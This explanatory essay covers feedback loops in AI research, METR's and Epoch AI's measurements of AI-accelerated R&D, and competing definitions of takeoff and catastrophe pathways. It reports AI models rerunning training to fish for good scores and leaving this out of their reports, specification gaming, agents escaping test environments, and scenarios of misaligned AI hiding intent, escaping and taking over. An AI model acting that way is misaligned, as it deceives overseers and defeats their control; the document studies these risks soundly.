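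Training time also limits the pace of progress. If each new generation needs two months of training, there can be at most six generations a year, however clever the researchers are. The philosopher Toby Ord shows in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* that growth can approach infinity at a fixed date only if the time each round of improvement takes quickly approaches zero. But he also describes growth that is faster than exponential and never reaches such a point, so a minimum training time would not rule out very rapid progress. Developers could also use better algorithms to shorten training instead of making each model larger.

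Some tasks may remain hard to automate even when AI does others extremely well. Suppose researchers spend half their time writing code and half deciding what to study, and AI makes the coding 12 times faster. The job then takes 54% as long as before, so research goes about 1.8 times as fast. Even if coding took no time, research could go only twice as fast.

Cunningham and colleagues find the same pattern in software itself. If a training run has two necessary parts that cost the same, and AI can improve only one of them, the total cost cannot fall by more than half. They expect such cases to produce "growth spurts", in which progress accelerates and then stalls until AI learns to improve the other part.

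Data could hold back some abilities more than others. Computers can check whether code runs or a proof is valid, so AI can generate its own practice material for such work. Transformer's *A data bottleneck could slow the superintelligence race* explains that this is why many people expect AI to master its own research before most other jobs. AI might then become excellent at improving algorithms while its judgement in fields such as business or medicine improved much more slowly. Interconnects' *Lossy self-improvement* adds that systems get harder to improve as they become more complicated, and that using more agents leads to more repetition.

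Any of these obstacles could be temporary. METR researchers who worked on the economics paper found that the evidence for each was not overwhelming, and they could not rule out a long and rapid acceleration.

### Thorstad's objections

Thorstad begins *Against the singularity hypothesis* by arguing that very few things grow faster and faster for long, so anyone who expects intelligence to do so should have strong evidence. The estimates of r lend this argument some support, since they fall on both sides of the threshold.

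Thorstad also argues that good ideas become harder to find. To keep doubling the density of computer chips every two years, the industry needed about 18 times as many researchers by the 2010s as in the early 1970s. This shows that β is greater than zero, but an explosion only requires β to be smaller than λ. While the number of researchers doubled about four times, the number of transistors on a chip doubled about twenty times, which implies an r of about 5. If the chips had been doing the research, that return would have been more than enough for progress to accelerate. Forethought reports similar figures for computing hardware, though it thinks they may be too high.

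A deeper objection concerns what it means for intelligence to grow. In fields such as chess and weather forecasting, exponential increases in computing power have brought roughly linear gains in performance. Thorstad infers that even if AI's inputs grew explosively, its intelligence might rise only steadily.

But whether a gain counts as linear depends on the scale. In chess, a player's odds of beating a given opponent multiply by ten with every 400 rating points, so linear growth in the rating is exponential growth in the odds. Neither scale is the true measure of chess intelligence. For the loop, the relevant measure is how much more research an AI can do after each improvement, which Cunningham and colleagues can estimate without defining intelligence.

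Thorstad adds that a single slow step can hold up a whole process, and that physical limits must eventually stop any growth. Both claims are right, but they don't establish when these limits would apply. Forethought sees no reason to think the limit is just above human ability, because humans are merely the first animals intelligent enough to do science.

Thorstad's case is strongest against Good's suggestion that an explosion is almost inevitable once AI reaches human level, and weaker against the possibility of a limited burst of progress. If AI improved a thousandfold and then levelled off, the most extreme predictions would be wrong, but people could still be unable to control the result.

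### Naam's estimate

In September 2026, the writer and futurist Ramez Naam estimated in *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?* that the loop would have to be roughly 5 to 10 times stronger just to sustain itself. Naam expects AI to keep improving very quickly and accepts that it will probably learn to do research without people one day. But he thinks that even then, each improvement would bring too little extra progress for a runaway explosion, unless someone made a major conceptual breakthrough.

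Naam supports this with OpenAI's data on how its own staff use AI. On research tasks that would take a person less than 15 minutes, OpenAI's models succeeded without help 86% of the time. The longest tasks they could finish with 80% reliability took people about 15 minutes. On METR's test of programming tasks, Anthropic's Mythos Preview could do three-hour tasks with the same reliability. Naam acknowledges that the tasks are different, but real research seems much harder for AI than the test suggests. In a later essay, *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam finds that from June to October the length of the tasks OpenAI's models could reliably finish grew much more slowly than forecasters had expected.

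This evidence is better at showing that AI can't yet do research alone than at showing how much it speeds up human researchers. A researcher who can hand over dozens of 15-minute tasks a day may work much faster, even if nobody would trust the AI with a week-long project.

In *Can a Million AI Agents Create Superintelligence?*, Naam also considers whether large numbers of agents could make up for a weak loop. Naam argues that a large group of agents can solve many problems quickly, but that adding agents helps much less with problems too hard for any one of them. If so, λ would be very low, and billions of copies of today's models might make few of the discoveries that an explosion requires.

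The economists Luis Garicano and Alex Imas reach a similar conclusion from company spending. According to Noahpinion's *Does it really matter if there's an intelligence explosion?*, they show that each unit of AI progress costs more than the last and conclude that ideas in AI research are probably getting harder to find. As with computer chips, rising costs alone don't determine whether AI could speed up research enough to offset them.

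The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel disagrees with all of this. He points out that AI failed at four-digit addition in 2023 and has since solved one of the most famous problems in mathematics in 88 hours. He thinks AI research is similar, because much of it consists of trying many promising ideas with great persistence. If so, measurements of today's weak feedback loop could soon be out of date. The comparison is flawed, because checking a proof takes few resources, while testing an idea for training a large model may require an expensive experiment.

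Cunningham and colleagues also find that the loop was below the threshold in September 2026, but they estimate that it would only have to be about 1.7 times stronger to reach it. Their estimate and Naam's are from the same year but differ by a factor of three to six, so neither can be very precise. This is another reason for caution about Naam's figure. Naam also wrote that there was no sign yet of faster AI progress, but METR published evidence of it two months later.

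### METR's assessment of Anthropic

From 12 August to 29 October 2026, METR studied whether AI was speeding up research at Anthropic, and on 5 November it published *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*. Anthropic gave METR data on its training runs and computing power, test results for unreleased models, and interviews with staff. According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), METR concluded that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025. It thought the true figure could be anywhere from 1.3 to 3 times.

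METR's main evidence was Anthropic's own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. Since October 2025, scores on it had risen 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Anthropic had earlier estimated 1.7 times, but that estimate left out the newest unreleased models. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that the omitted models included three that had finished training between July and October.

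The cause is harder to establish than the acceleration. METR was confident that Anthropic had not simply increased its training compute faster than before, and guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of the speed-up. If the rate of progress rose from 1 to 2 and AI supplied 80% of the increase, the rate would have been about 1.2 without AI. AI would then be making Anthropic's progress about 1.7 times as fast.

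Staff reported much larger gains in informal polls. Users of the most capable internal model said on average that it made them about 12 times as productive. METR treated this as very weak evidence because people had answered with little thought and because, as in the coding example above, a large gain on part of the work doesn't speed up the whole company equally.

Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR considered most useful. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reports that Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish said the details were commercially sensitive and could show other companies how to go faster. He accepted that removing them made METR's work harder to check. Outsiders therefore have to rely largely on METR's judgement for the 80% figure.

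They have some reason to trust it, because METR does not take payment from AI companies for its work and disagreed with Anthropic's own account. Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns as Claude Models Show Early Signs* (2026) reports that Anthropic said in August that AI had made its research significantly faster but had not yet doubled its speed. METR said that the company's public report from that month understated the acceleration, according to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*. On 10 November, Anthropic declared that it had met its own threshold for AI-accelerated progress, based on what it expected from future models.

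Critics question the causes. Hyperdimensional's *Iron Makes Iron*, by an OpenAI employee writing in a personal capacity, mentions the objection that Anthropic's spending on computing power has grown even faster than its models' abilities. METR's finding about training only partly answers this, since companies use most of their research computing for experiments. Anthropic had also said that an earlier jump in ability, which came with its Mythos model, was due to human research done without significant help from AI, as quoted in *Over eight months of progress in two*. This is compatible with METR's estimate if AI became much more useful afterwards, and METR did find that AI's contribution had grown over time.

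METR saw reasons its estimate could be too high. The index consists of tasks that are easy to check, and AI may be improving faster on those than on others. Progress between 2023 and 2025 may also have been unusually slow, which would make the later period look fast by comparison. But the pace could rise further as AI takes over more research tasks. METR found no evidence of a serious obstacle in the next 12 months, but it had changed its mind about this several times during the study and was not confident.

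Even so, the result surprised some people who follow the field closely. Zvi Mowshowitz notes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times for the year. Mowshowitz thinks AI could be doing all of this research within a year if the trend continues.

### How much of the research Claude leads

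In a September 2026 post on measuring the pace of AI development, Anthropic estimated that its model Claude led 26% of the company's AI research and development work in August, under human supervision, up from less than 1% in February. Anthropic got these numbers by having its own models rate the work.

Naam notes that Anthropic's graph shows AI leading or collaborating on more than 90% of research tasks, but completing none of them on its own. The share of tasks that AI leads also can't be used to calculate how much it speeds up research. If Claude takes over a quarter of the work and does it no faster than people did, research speeds up only if those people do other useful work.

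Other figures from Anthropic suggest that Claude's judgement has also improved. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* describes an internal experiment in which Claude had to choose the next step at difficult points in real research projects. In November 2025, its choice was at least as good as the human researcher's in 51% of cases, and by April 2026 this had risen to 64%. Choosing the next step is one of the tasks most likely to hold up research once AI can write the code.

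A rise from under 1% to 26% in six months is remarkable even if the exact numbers are wrong. But models may overrate work done by models. To find out by how much, someone outside Anthropic would have to rate a sample of the same tasks. Epoch AI had the same kind of problem when it asked models to report on their own research.

### Epoch AI's test of invention

*Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes Epoch AI's test of whether AI could carry out a whole research project, from the first idea to a working method. Epoch AI chose a recent human invention, a training technique called Self-Distillation Policy Optimization, in which a model learns from its own earlier mistakes. It then gave the same problem to two models that had never seen the invention, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. Each had 3,000 hours of computing on specialised chips and no internet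 access. Epoch AI asked them to invent a method that beat a strong existing one, and compared their gains with those of the human method.

Neither model came close to matching the human method. On a generous reading, GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 35% of the human method's improvement, but its own method made training much slower. After adjusting for the slowdown, Epoch AI put the figure at 15%, and even that gain seems to have come from copying techniques the model already knew. Fable 5 made no real improvement.

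Both models made their results look better than they were. They repeated almost identical training runs until chance produced a good score, and their written reasoning shows that they knew this was misleading. Fable 5 described the repeats as "purely to fish for better checkpoints" (saved versions of a model). Its final report mentioned them only briefly, and GPT-5.6 Sol's did not mention them. A company using such agents would need people to check every result, which would cancel much of the time saved.

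The models also had trouble getting a known method to work, so better ideas alone would not have been enough. Two newer models, GPT-6 Astra and Fable 5.1, had probably seen the human method during training, but neither matched its results. Fable 5 also fell short when Epoch AI gave it the original paper.

The test covers only one invention, and the models might have done better on another. But its results are consistent with an experiment by the AI company Prime Intellect, in which no model produced a fundamentally new method and the best results all used ingredients similar to published ones. Models do much better when the goal is precise. *Fable is SOTA at CIFAR speedrun and specification gaming* reports that Fable 5 set a record for training a small image-recognition network quickly, and that it tended to exploit loopholes in the task.

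### Why the measurements point different ways

METR measured how fast a company of people and AI systems improves its models, while Epoch AI measured what AI can invent without people. A company can double the speed at which it improves its models with AI that never has an original idea, if its staff have enough ideas and AI helps them test more. Anthropic's 26% counts work that AI leads while people supervise, so it falls between the two measurements.

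The models also differ. Epoch AI's main test used Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, while METR's data included unreleased models that Anthropic had finished training as late as October. Some of the gap may come from a few months of progress. Epoch AI plans to repeat its test. If a model invented a good method without having seen it, that would remove one of the strongest reasons to think people are still essential.

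None of these measurements shows whether the loop can sustain itself. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) explains why, using a number much like the reproduction number of a disease. If each infected person infects fewer than one other on average, an outbreak dies out, but a city can still have many cases if travellers keep bringing the disease in. Similarly, AI research can go very fast because a company has good staff, plenty of chips and useful tools, even if each improvement leads to a smaller one. A loop can also become strong enough to sustain itself before anyone sees progress accelerate.

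A doubling of Anthropic's speed could therefore be a one-time gain from better tools or the beginning of an intelligence explosion. To tell which, researchers would need to know whether the pace keeps rising when a company stops adding staff and chips. No leading company is likely to try that, so researchers have to estimate the effect of AI from data collected while companies are also adding staff and chips. The companies hold the most useful data, and Anthropic has already withheld much of its own.

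## Where writers on takeoff draw the line

An early AI catastrophe happens while people still do most of the work of improving AI, so separating it from an intelligence explosion requires deciding when that period ends. Some of the markers proposed by writers on takeoff depend on how capable the leading AI is, others on how fast the world economy grows, and one on whether people can still change the outcome. AI Impacts, a research group that studies the future of AI, describes the criteria for takeoff as "generally ambiguous". Two people who agree on the date of a disaster can therefore disagree about whether it came before takeoff.

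### One AI outgrows the world

Yudkowsky draws the line at the moment when a single AI becomes too capable for the rest of the world to control, an event known as "foom" or a hard takeoff. According to *Distinguishing definitions of takeoff*, he expected recursive self-improvement to cause foom but later suggested that foom could happen without it.

The economist Robin Hanson opposed this view in a long debate with Yudkowsky. Hanson thinks it unlikely that one AI project, or even a few, will get that far ahead of everyone else. But he has argued that change could still be fast, with machine intelligence making the world economy double within months. If Hanson is right, foom never happens, and every AI disaster counts as coming "before" it, even one in an economy that doubles several times a year. Yudkowsky's marker can therefore separate an early catastrophe from a takeover by one runaway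 system, but not from an explosion that many projects share.

### From human level to superintelligence

In his book *Superintelligence*, Bostrom defined takeoff by the time between roughly human-level AI and superintelligence. According to *Superintelligence 6*, a reading-group guide to the book, he called a takeoff slow if it lasted decades or centuries, moderate if it lasted months or years, and fast if it lasted minutes to days. Bostrom considered a fast or moderate takeoff likely. The length matters because it limits how people can respond. For example, governments could pass laws during a takeoff that lasted decades but not one that lasted two days.

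Bostrom also described a "crossover", the point after which an AI's improvement comes mainly from its own work rather than from others'. On his illustrative curve, AI reaches crossover after human level. The guide uses Google to show how far an ordinary tool is from this point. If Google made its search 10% faster, and its staff spent 0.5% of their working hours searching, they would save 0.05% of their time, so their next improvement would arrive only 1.0005 times as fast.

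Crossover is Bostrom's milestone closest to the end of the period in which an early catastrophe can happen, but his takeoff starts before crossover. If a human-level AI caused a disaster while people still did most AI research, the disaster would be an early catastrophe and would also fall within Bostrom's takeoff.

The start of takeoff is hard to identify because AI passes people at some tasks long before others. The researcher Tobias Baumann therefore proposed measuring how quickly the share of the world economy held by autonomous AI systems rises, which doesn't require anyone to decide when AI has reached human level. Other critics object to measuring takeoff in months and years. They would prefer to compare its length with the work needed to make AI safe, although that is harder to measure.

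Bostrom suggested that a human-level AI might improve quickly by reading the internet. A participant in the reading group objected that such an AI would probably have read most of it on the way to human level. This is what happened with language models. When developers use up easy gains early, more of the change comes before Bostrom's line.

The end of takeoff is also open to interpretation. Cotton-Barratt and Ord offer two possible endings: AI that far exceeds people in almost every area, or a world in which AI does almost all economically productive work. The second could come years after the first, because companies and governments may be slow to use an AI that could already do the work.

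### Christiano's economic test

Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, proposed a test based on economic growth. Takeoff is slow if world output doubles over a complete four-year period before it first doubles in a single year, and fast if the one-year doubling comes without an earlier four-year doubling. The four-year period has to end before the one-year period begins, because any four years that included most of a sudden boom would also show a doubling. If output never doubles in a year, there is no takeoff in this sense.

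An economy that grows by 3% a year doubles in about 23 years. It has to grow by about 19% a year to double in four years, so even a "slow" takeoff would transform most people's lives.

Christiano expects a slow takeoff because people can usually build a worse version of a technology first, and the worse version is often nearly as useful. He therefore thinks that "merely very powerful" AI will change the world before incredibly powerful AI exists. *Comparison of AI takeoff scenarios*, a wiki page that sorts the main positions, also quotes him as saying that an intelligence explosion seems very likely, and his disagreement with Yudkowsky is about what happens before it.

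Yudkowsky and Christiano (2021) debated this in a chat that began with Yudkowsky's replies to Christiano's essay. Yudkowsky mainly expects world output to grow by about 5% a year until an AI suddenly kills everyone. Output would never double in four years, and there would be no period of wild growth to serve as a warning.

Yudkowsky gave several reasons why an AI that was almost as good might have little effect. He argued that chimpanzees have at least 95% of the brain technology that humans have, but nowhere near 10% of humans' effect on the environment. Some abilities also matter only when they are nearly complete. An AI that could hide 95% of the meaning of its actions would do nothing suspicious, because its operators would catch it, so it would act only once it could hide everything. And weak AI may never get the chance to transform the economy, because regulators take so long to approve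 new products. Astral Codex Ten's *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* gives the example of self-driving cars. AI might learn to drive a few years before it destroys the world, but companies could need longer than that to get permission to sell the cars.

Christiano responded to the chimpanzee comparison in his essay by arguing that evolution did not select chimpanzees for their ability to do science or build machines, so their lack of it is no surprise. Developers do try to make AI useful, so he argued that its usefulness should rise more steadily. Yudkowsky replied that evolution still produced a small change to a chimpanzee-like brain that opened up a huge range of new abilities, and that AI developers might find a similar change. He accepted, though, that current training methods somewhat favor the gradual path.

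Events since then support Christiano's view that AI will have important effects before superintelligence. AI far below that level has gained hundreds of millions of users, taken over part of the research at leading companies and broken into government systems. But these events don't test his prediction about output or rule out a sudden jump later.

The dispute affects how likely a catastrophe is before superintelligence arrives. Suppose the chance of one is 1% a year once AI is good enough to help attackers. If superintelligence arrives two years later, the total chance is about 2%, and if it arrives ten years later, nearly 10%. If Christiano is right, the yearly chance would probably also rise, because companies and armies would be giving AI more and more to do. If Yudkowsky is right, the risk is smaller but does not disappear, because an AI that has hardly affected economic growth could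 still help attackers make a virus.

The economic test can also give odd results. *A "slow takeoff" might still look fast* points out that AI could develop gradually and still have little effect on total output until shortly before it became transformative. Suppose AI produces 1% of world output, and its output quadruples every year while the rest grows by 3%. Starting from 100, total output would reach about 172 after three years and 367 after four. It would more than double in one year without an earlier four-year doubling, so takeoff would count as fast by Christiano's test, even though AI's output had grown at a constant rate. If AI's output only tripled each year, takeoff would count as slow.

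### Davidson's share of tasks

Tom Davidson, who studied takeoff speeds for Open Philanthropy, defines takeoff by what AI can do rather than by its effect on economic growth. In *What a compute-centric framework says about AI takeoff*, takeoff begins when AI could readily perform 20% of the world's cognitive tasks, weighted by their economic value in 2022, and ends when AI could perform all of them as well as a human professional. The words "could readily" matter because employers may not yet use the AI for those tasks.

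Davidson's best guess is that training an AI to do all the tasks takes 10,000 times as much effective computing power as training one to do 20% of them. Effective computing power counts better algorithms as well as more chips. He expected it to grow more than fivefold a year during takeoff, and possibly 100-fold. Closing the gap would take almost six years at fivefold growth (5^5.7 is about 10,000) and two years at 100-fold growth.

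Davidson put the chance that takeoff would last less than a year at about 25%, less than three years at 50% and less than ten years at 80%, assuming that AI able to do every cognitive task arrives by 2100. He called these numbers "not robust". When he counted only tasks in AI research and development, the chance of a takeoff in under three years fell to about 30%, because AI would start to automate that work earlier and takeoff would therefore be measured from an earlier date.

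Davidson expected superintelligence within a year after takeoff in this sense, unless people chose to go slower. Astral Codex Ten's *Davidson On Takeoff Speeds* compares this kind of progress to skiing down Mount Everest, where no point is much higher than the point a millimetre away but the descent is still terrifying.

The 20% line comes early, so takeoff as Davidson defines it includes many disasters that other writers would place before takeoff. Crossing the line may also be no sign that superintelligence is near. Davidson notes that people may have automated more than 80% of the cognitive work of 1700, when most people farmed, with machines that could never have done the rest. AI could likewise automate a fifth of today's tasks because they suit it unusually well, then take decades to learn the others.

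Davidson distinguishes this growth in ability from growth in AI's effects. If AI does what people want, he expects it to gain the remaining abilities in about three years, but companies and governments might take about ten to put it to work on nearly all tasks. Workers would resist losing their jobs, and people would be reluctant to leave important decisions to machines. If AI is misaligned, its effects could grow faster than its abilities, because many systems might start acting against people as soon as they realised they could succeed.

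Davidson expected AI to be able to do more than 60% of cognitive tasks, and probably more than 85%, before it could take power from humanity. If he is right, there will be a period when AI can do most cognitive tasks but can't yet take over. An AI-aided attack or a failure of automated infrastructure could easily happen during that period. But he also saw about a 15% chance that AI would be able to take over before it added $3 trillion a year to the economy, a level he equated with automating about 6% of tasks.

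More recent forecasts place the line much later. AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) predicts when AI will reach milestones including an "Automated Coder" that can do all of a company's coding. METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026) uses "takeoff" to mean the period between a superhuman AI researcher and superintelligence, and treats the years before that as a separate question. By this definition, AI could automate most of the economy's cognitive tasks before takeoff began.

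### The point of no return

The forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo objects to judging takeoff by economic growth at all. In *Against GDP as a metric for timelines and takeoff speeds*, he argues for focusing on the "point of no return", when people lose most of their ability to reduce the risk from AI. This might be the day a misaligned AI attacks, but it would more likely come earlier, perhaps when developers finish training the AI or first put it to use. Despite the name, he expects people to lose influence gradually.

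Several developments could take people past this point before the economy speeds up. AI can transform the economy only if it is cheaper than the workers it replaces and companies build new products and factories. But a single AI might be able to become the power behind a political leader, even if it cost a million dollars a day to run. It might not need to take over a government, either. If its developers had used a faulty safety method, it could support the officials who already believed the method worked, and the researchers who disagreed would lose the argument.

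Weaker AI could have the same effect when people use it. A company that dismissed the risks might use its models to win over politicians, or rival powers might keep their best AI secret and never use it to boost the economy. Persuasive AI could damage public debate so badly that people could no longer agree on what to do. A war or an engineered pandemic could also end humanity's prospects, so some early catastrophes would themselves be points of no return.

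Kokotajlo also points out that European powers ruled much of the Americas and controlled many of the world's ports by 1700, but world output didn't begin to grow much faster until around 1850. He thinks many of the conquered peoples had passed the point of no return long before the Industrial Revolution sped up growth.

Christiano disputed this in the comments, arguing that economic life was already changing dramatically by 1700. Britain's population grew by 0.14% a year from 1000 to 1500, which was fast by historical standards, and by 0.39% a year over the next two centuries. Kokotajlo accepted that his example was weaker than he had thought, but still expected that the point of no return could come before faster growth. He had never claimed that it must, and in the original post he allowed that it could come years afterwards.

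A marker based on world averages can also miss a loss of power that starts in one place. A ruler in Mexico in 1519, for example, would have learned little from figures on British population growth, however fast it was.

Kokotajlo would call a takeoff slower if the time before the point of no return had more of five features: warning shots (harmful but survivable AI incidents that could move people to act), variety among AI systems, awareness of the risks, several competing powers and visible upheaval. These features are closer than a growth rate to what governments need to know, but they leave more to judgement, and it would be hard to say how much of each was present on any given day.

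### Turchin and Denkenberger's stages

The markers so far divide history into before and after, or mark the beginning and end of takeoff. In *Classification of Global Catastrophic Risks Connected with Artificial Intelligence*, Turchin and Denkenberger instead divide AI's development into three stages. They count only disasters that would cause human extinction or end civilisation, so they would exclude an attack that killed ten million people.

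Narrow AI can be superhuman in one field but does not improve itself. Its main dangers include infrastructure accidents, AI-aided biological weapons, swarms of small armed drones, and computer viruses that adapt to many kinds of machine. A failure in one field would probably not cause extinction, but several at once might. Turchin and Denkenberger think methods for controlling superintelligence would probably not work here, because narrow AI depends mainly on the people who use it.

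Young AI is more capable than most people and has begun to improve itself, but is not yet superintelligent. In their account, it turns against its creators, escapes and hides while it gathers strength. They expect it to use crude methods, such as provoking a nuclear war or making a fairly simple biological weapon, because it has little time before its owners might switch it off or another AI might overtake it.

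Once mature AI has taken over the world, the danger comes from what it does with its power. It might use up the Earth's resources for a goal that has nothing to do with people, or pursue a badly worded definition of human happiness. It might also break down after people have come to depend on it for everything.

Turchin and Denkenberger conclude that different catastrophes dominate at each stage and that no single solution can prevent them all. They expect the risk to peak between the first self-improving AI and the moment when one or more AIs gain power over the whole world. They reached these conclusions by listing and sorting scenarios and left the probability of each to later work, so their list can show that the dangers differ between stages but not which is largest.

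The boundaries between stages are also less clear than the names suggest. Terrorists with narrow AI and a young AI in hiding could cause the same outbreak by releasing an engineered virus. The two cases would differ in who chose to release it and whether anyone could have stopped them. In 2026, OpenAI's agents escaped from test environments, which Turchin and Denkenberger expected of young AI, but those agents were not improving themselves.

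The classification also makes foom look less certain. Turchin and Denkenberger estimated that about 100 teams were working on general AI and would succeed within two years of each other. If those successes were evenly spaced, there would be one about every seven days. A takeoff that lasted months would then overlap with many others, and perhaps no single AI would get far enough ahead to dominate. The even spacing is an assumption, however, and a few companies with most of the world's AI chips could be much further ahead of the rest.

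### One timeline, several answers

Suppose AI can readily do 20% of cognitive tasks in year 0 and all of them by year 3. The leading system reaches roughly human level in year 2, though it still can't do a few kinds of work, and becomes superintelligent in year 4. World output doubles between years 1 and 5, then doubles again by year 6. At the start of year 1, a group uses AI to design a virus that kills several million people.

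| Marker | Takeoff begins | Takeoff ends | The attack comes |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI could do 20%, then 100%, of cognitive tasks | Year 0 | Year 3 | During takeoff |
| Human level to superintelligence | Year 2 | Year 4 | One year before takeoff |
| First one-year doubling of world output | Year 5 | No fixed end | Four years before takeoff |

Davidson would place the attack within takeoff, while Bostrom and Christiano would place it before. Christiano's placement requires some interpretation, because his test covers how fast takeoff is but not when it starts. The table uses the first one-year doubling as the start. If takeoff started with the four-year doubling instead, the attack would come just as it began.

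If the attack came halfway through year 3 instead, it would come after takeoff for Davidson, during it for Bostrom and still before it for Christiano. This takeoff is slow by Christiano's test, because output doubles over four years before it first doubles in a single year. Bostrom would call it moderate, because AI goes from human level to superintelligence in two years.

The attack came three years before foom if one company's superintelligence outgrew everyone else in year 4. If several companies stayed level, foom never happened. The timeline doesn't contain enough information to place Kokotajlo's marker, the point of no return. If a company put a misaligned AI in charge of its own safety tests in year 3 and nobody ever regained control, the point of no return would be in year 3, two years before output finished its first doubling.

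It is also unclear whether people were still doing most AI research when the attack happened. Davidson guessed that by the time AI could do 20% of cognitive tasks in the wider economy, it would have automated between 20% and 40% of the cognitive tasks in AI research. If the share was 20% in year 0, people were probably still doing most of the research a year later, and the attack was an early catastrophe. If it was 40%, AI might have been doing more than half of the research by then.

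The choice of marker matters when people use it to plan, though it doesn't change how many people died or what could have stopped the attackers. When the attack came, a government that had promised to tighten its defences "before takeoff" would already be late by Davidson's marker, but by Christiano's it would think it had another four years.

### Whether people could see the line in time

Growth figures would arrive too late, since in the timeline nobody could confirm the four-year doubling until year 5, a year after superintelligence. A year or two of 19% growth would be an obvious warning, but only if AI affected the economy as early as Christiano expects. If Yudkowsky is right, growth would look normal until the end. Kokotajlo thinks the share prices of AI companies would be a better guide than world output because investors look ahead, but still not a good one.

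Human-level AI might arrive without people generally agreeing that it has. In January 2026, Ajeya Cotra wrote in the newsletter Planned Obsolescence that some people already believed Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 had more or less reached artificial general intelligence. Cotra disagreed, partly because the model could not run a profitable vending machine, but thought the term "artificial general intelligence" was too vague for the argument to be worth much.

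Cotra proposed a clearer milestone, a "self-sufficient AI population", meaning AI systems that could keep running and copying themselves if every human died, using robots to maintain power stations and make chips. Cotra thought this more likely than not within ten years. The milestone matters for extinction because an AI that killed everyone before reaching it would soon lose power. But even with this milestone, Cotra expected a period when AI did most of the work and nobody knew whether the remaining people were essential. An AI might take over while it still depended on people, so Cotra warned against waiting for the milestone before trying to control AI.

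Davidson's marker could in principle give more warning, because researchers can test what AI can do before employers use it. The tests would have to cover the whole economy, including long projects and work that is hard to grade. For AI research, companies already collect some of the data. Anthropic estimates that Claude leads 26% of the work, which is above 20%, but this doesn't prove that AI could readily have done that work without supervision.

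Forecasts can't replace such tests yet. In the AI Futures Project's model, one uncertain number controls how quickly AI becomes able to do longer tasks. METR found that changing this number could move the predicted arrival of the Automated Coder from 2028 to 2049. METR suspected that direct measurements of how much AI speeds up people's work would give a narrower range.

The point of no return is the most important of these lines and probably the hardest to see. To see it, people would have to know they could no longer change the outcome, but a misaligned AI would have good reason to make them think they still could. They might recognise it only years later, if at all.

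A clear line would be easier to act on. *How do takeoff speeds affect the probability of bad outcomes* compares a fast takeoff to the first nuclear bomb test, where people could identify the project and the moment of danger, and contrasts both with dangers that build up gradually, like climate change. The paper's guess is that people would stop a project if they could see that it was the dangerous one and had clear arguments about the risk. But a sudden takeoff inside one company might leave outsiders no time to identify the project.

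None of the proposed markers is early and clear enough to show exactly when to switch from preventing one danger to preventing the other. Rough indicators are more useful, such as the share of AI research that AI does or a sustained rise in the speed of progress. People can act on them before AI crosses the line, though this will cause some false alarms. Anthropic's threshold for AI-accelerated progress works this way because it also covers progress that the company expects but has not yet seen.

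If takeoff is gradual, the line may not exist. Eric Drexler, a researcher who expects AI to develop as many separate services, regards self-improvement as a matter of degree. At one extreme the whole world works to improve an AI, and at the other a single AI improves only itself. Companies can move between these extremes by handing research tasks to AI one at a time, so the explosion need not start on any particular day.

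Astral Codex Ten describes what such a period might be like, drawing on Davidson's forecast and conversations with Kokotajlo. People give millions of AI systems control over more and more of the economy, partly because a country that refused would fall behind its rivals. Some of the systems are misaligned, but none can take over alone. There are more warnings than in Yudkowsky's scenario, and people can recover from their first few mistakes. People may gradually lose power without the AI ever rebelling at a particular moment. All of this could happen in three or four years, so people would still have to act quickly.

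Suppose that in the second of those years AI did half of all AI research, and an automated defence system started a war. People would have caused the disaster through the familiar mistake of giving a machine too much control. But AI research might also have been moving so fast that the system was too new for anyone to have tested it properly. Assigning such a war to only one of the two risks would be arbitrary. The two-way split still works for an attack with today's models or a takeover by superintelligence, but a gradual takeoff adds years between them when the same event can fit both descriptions.

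## Why the two are thought to differ in kind

An intelligence explosion could be a different kind of danger from an early AI catastrophe, even if nobody can say exactly when takeoff begins. People who think so usually argue that an explosion would leave less time to react and no second attempt after a failure. They also expect the AI to oppose attempts to correct it, and the loss to be permanent. These arguments mostly concern one outcome, in which a misaligned superintelligence takes power from people.

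### From self-improving AI to catastrophe

Barrett and Baum (2016), in *A Model of Pathways to Artificial Superintelligence Catastrophe*, divide this outcome into five steps:

1. People create a "seed AI", which can improve its own software or hardware.
2. The seed AI does so, starting a takeoff of more and more intelligent AIs.
3. The takeoff produces one or more superintelligences.
4. The superintelligences gain a decisive strategic advantage over humanity.
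5. They use it to cause a global catastrophe, such as human extinction.

Each step depends on the one before it, so people could prevent this outcome by stopping any one of them. They could decide not to build a seed AI, or limit how far it can improve itself. They could confine a superintelligence, or use other AIs to restrain it, so that it never gains a decisive advantage. Even if it gained one, people would be safe as long as they had given it goals that don't lead it to harm them. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) propose that states interrupt this sequence by threatening to sabotage any rival that tries to dominate the world with AI.

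Barrett and Baum also draw the outcome as a fault tree, a diagram that engineers use to show which combinations of failures lead to an accident. The outcome requires six conditions: superintelligence is reachable through self-improvement, somebody builds a seed AI, containment fails, people's attempts to make the AI's goals safe fail, the AI does not make its own goals safe, and nothing deters it from acting on them.

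Barrett and Baum did not estimate probabilities, but if each of the six conditions had a 70% chance of holding, given that the earlier ones did, the chance of catastrophe would be 0.7^6, or about 12%. Halving the chance of any one condition would halve that to about 6%, and ruling one out would reduce it to zero.

An early catastrophe seems harder to prevent in this way because it could happen by several separate routes. If a pandemic, a cyber attack, an infrastructure failure and a war each had an independent 1% chance, the chance of at least one would be 3.9%. Ruling out the pandemic would still leave 3.0%.

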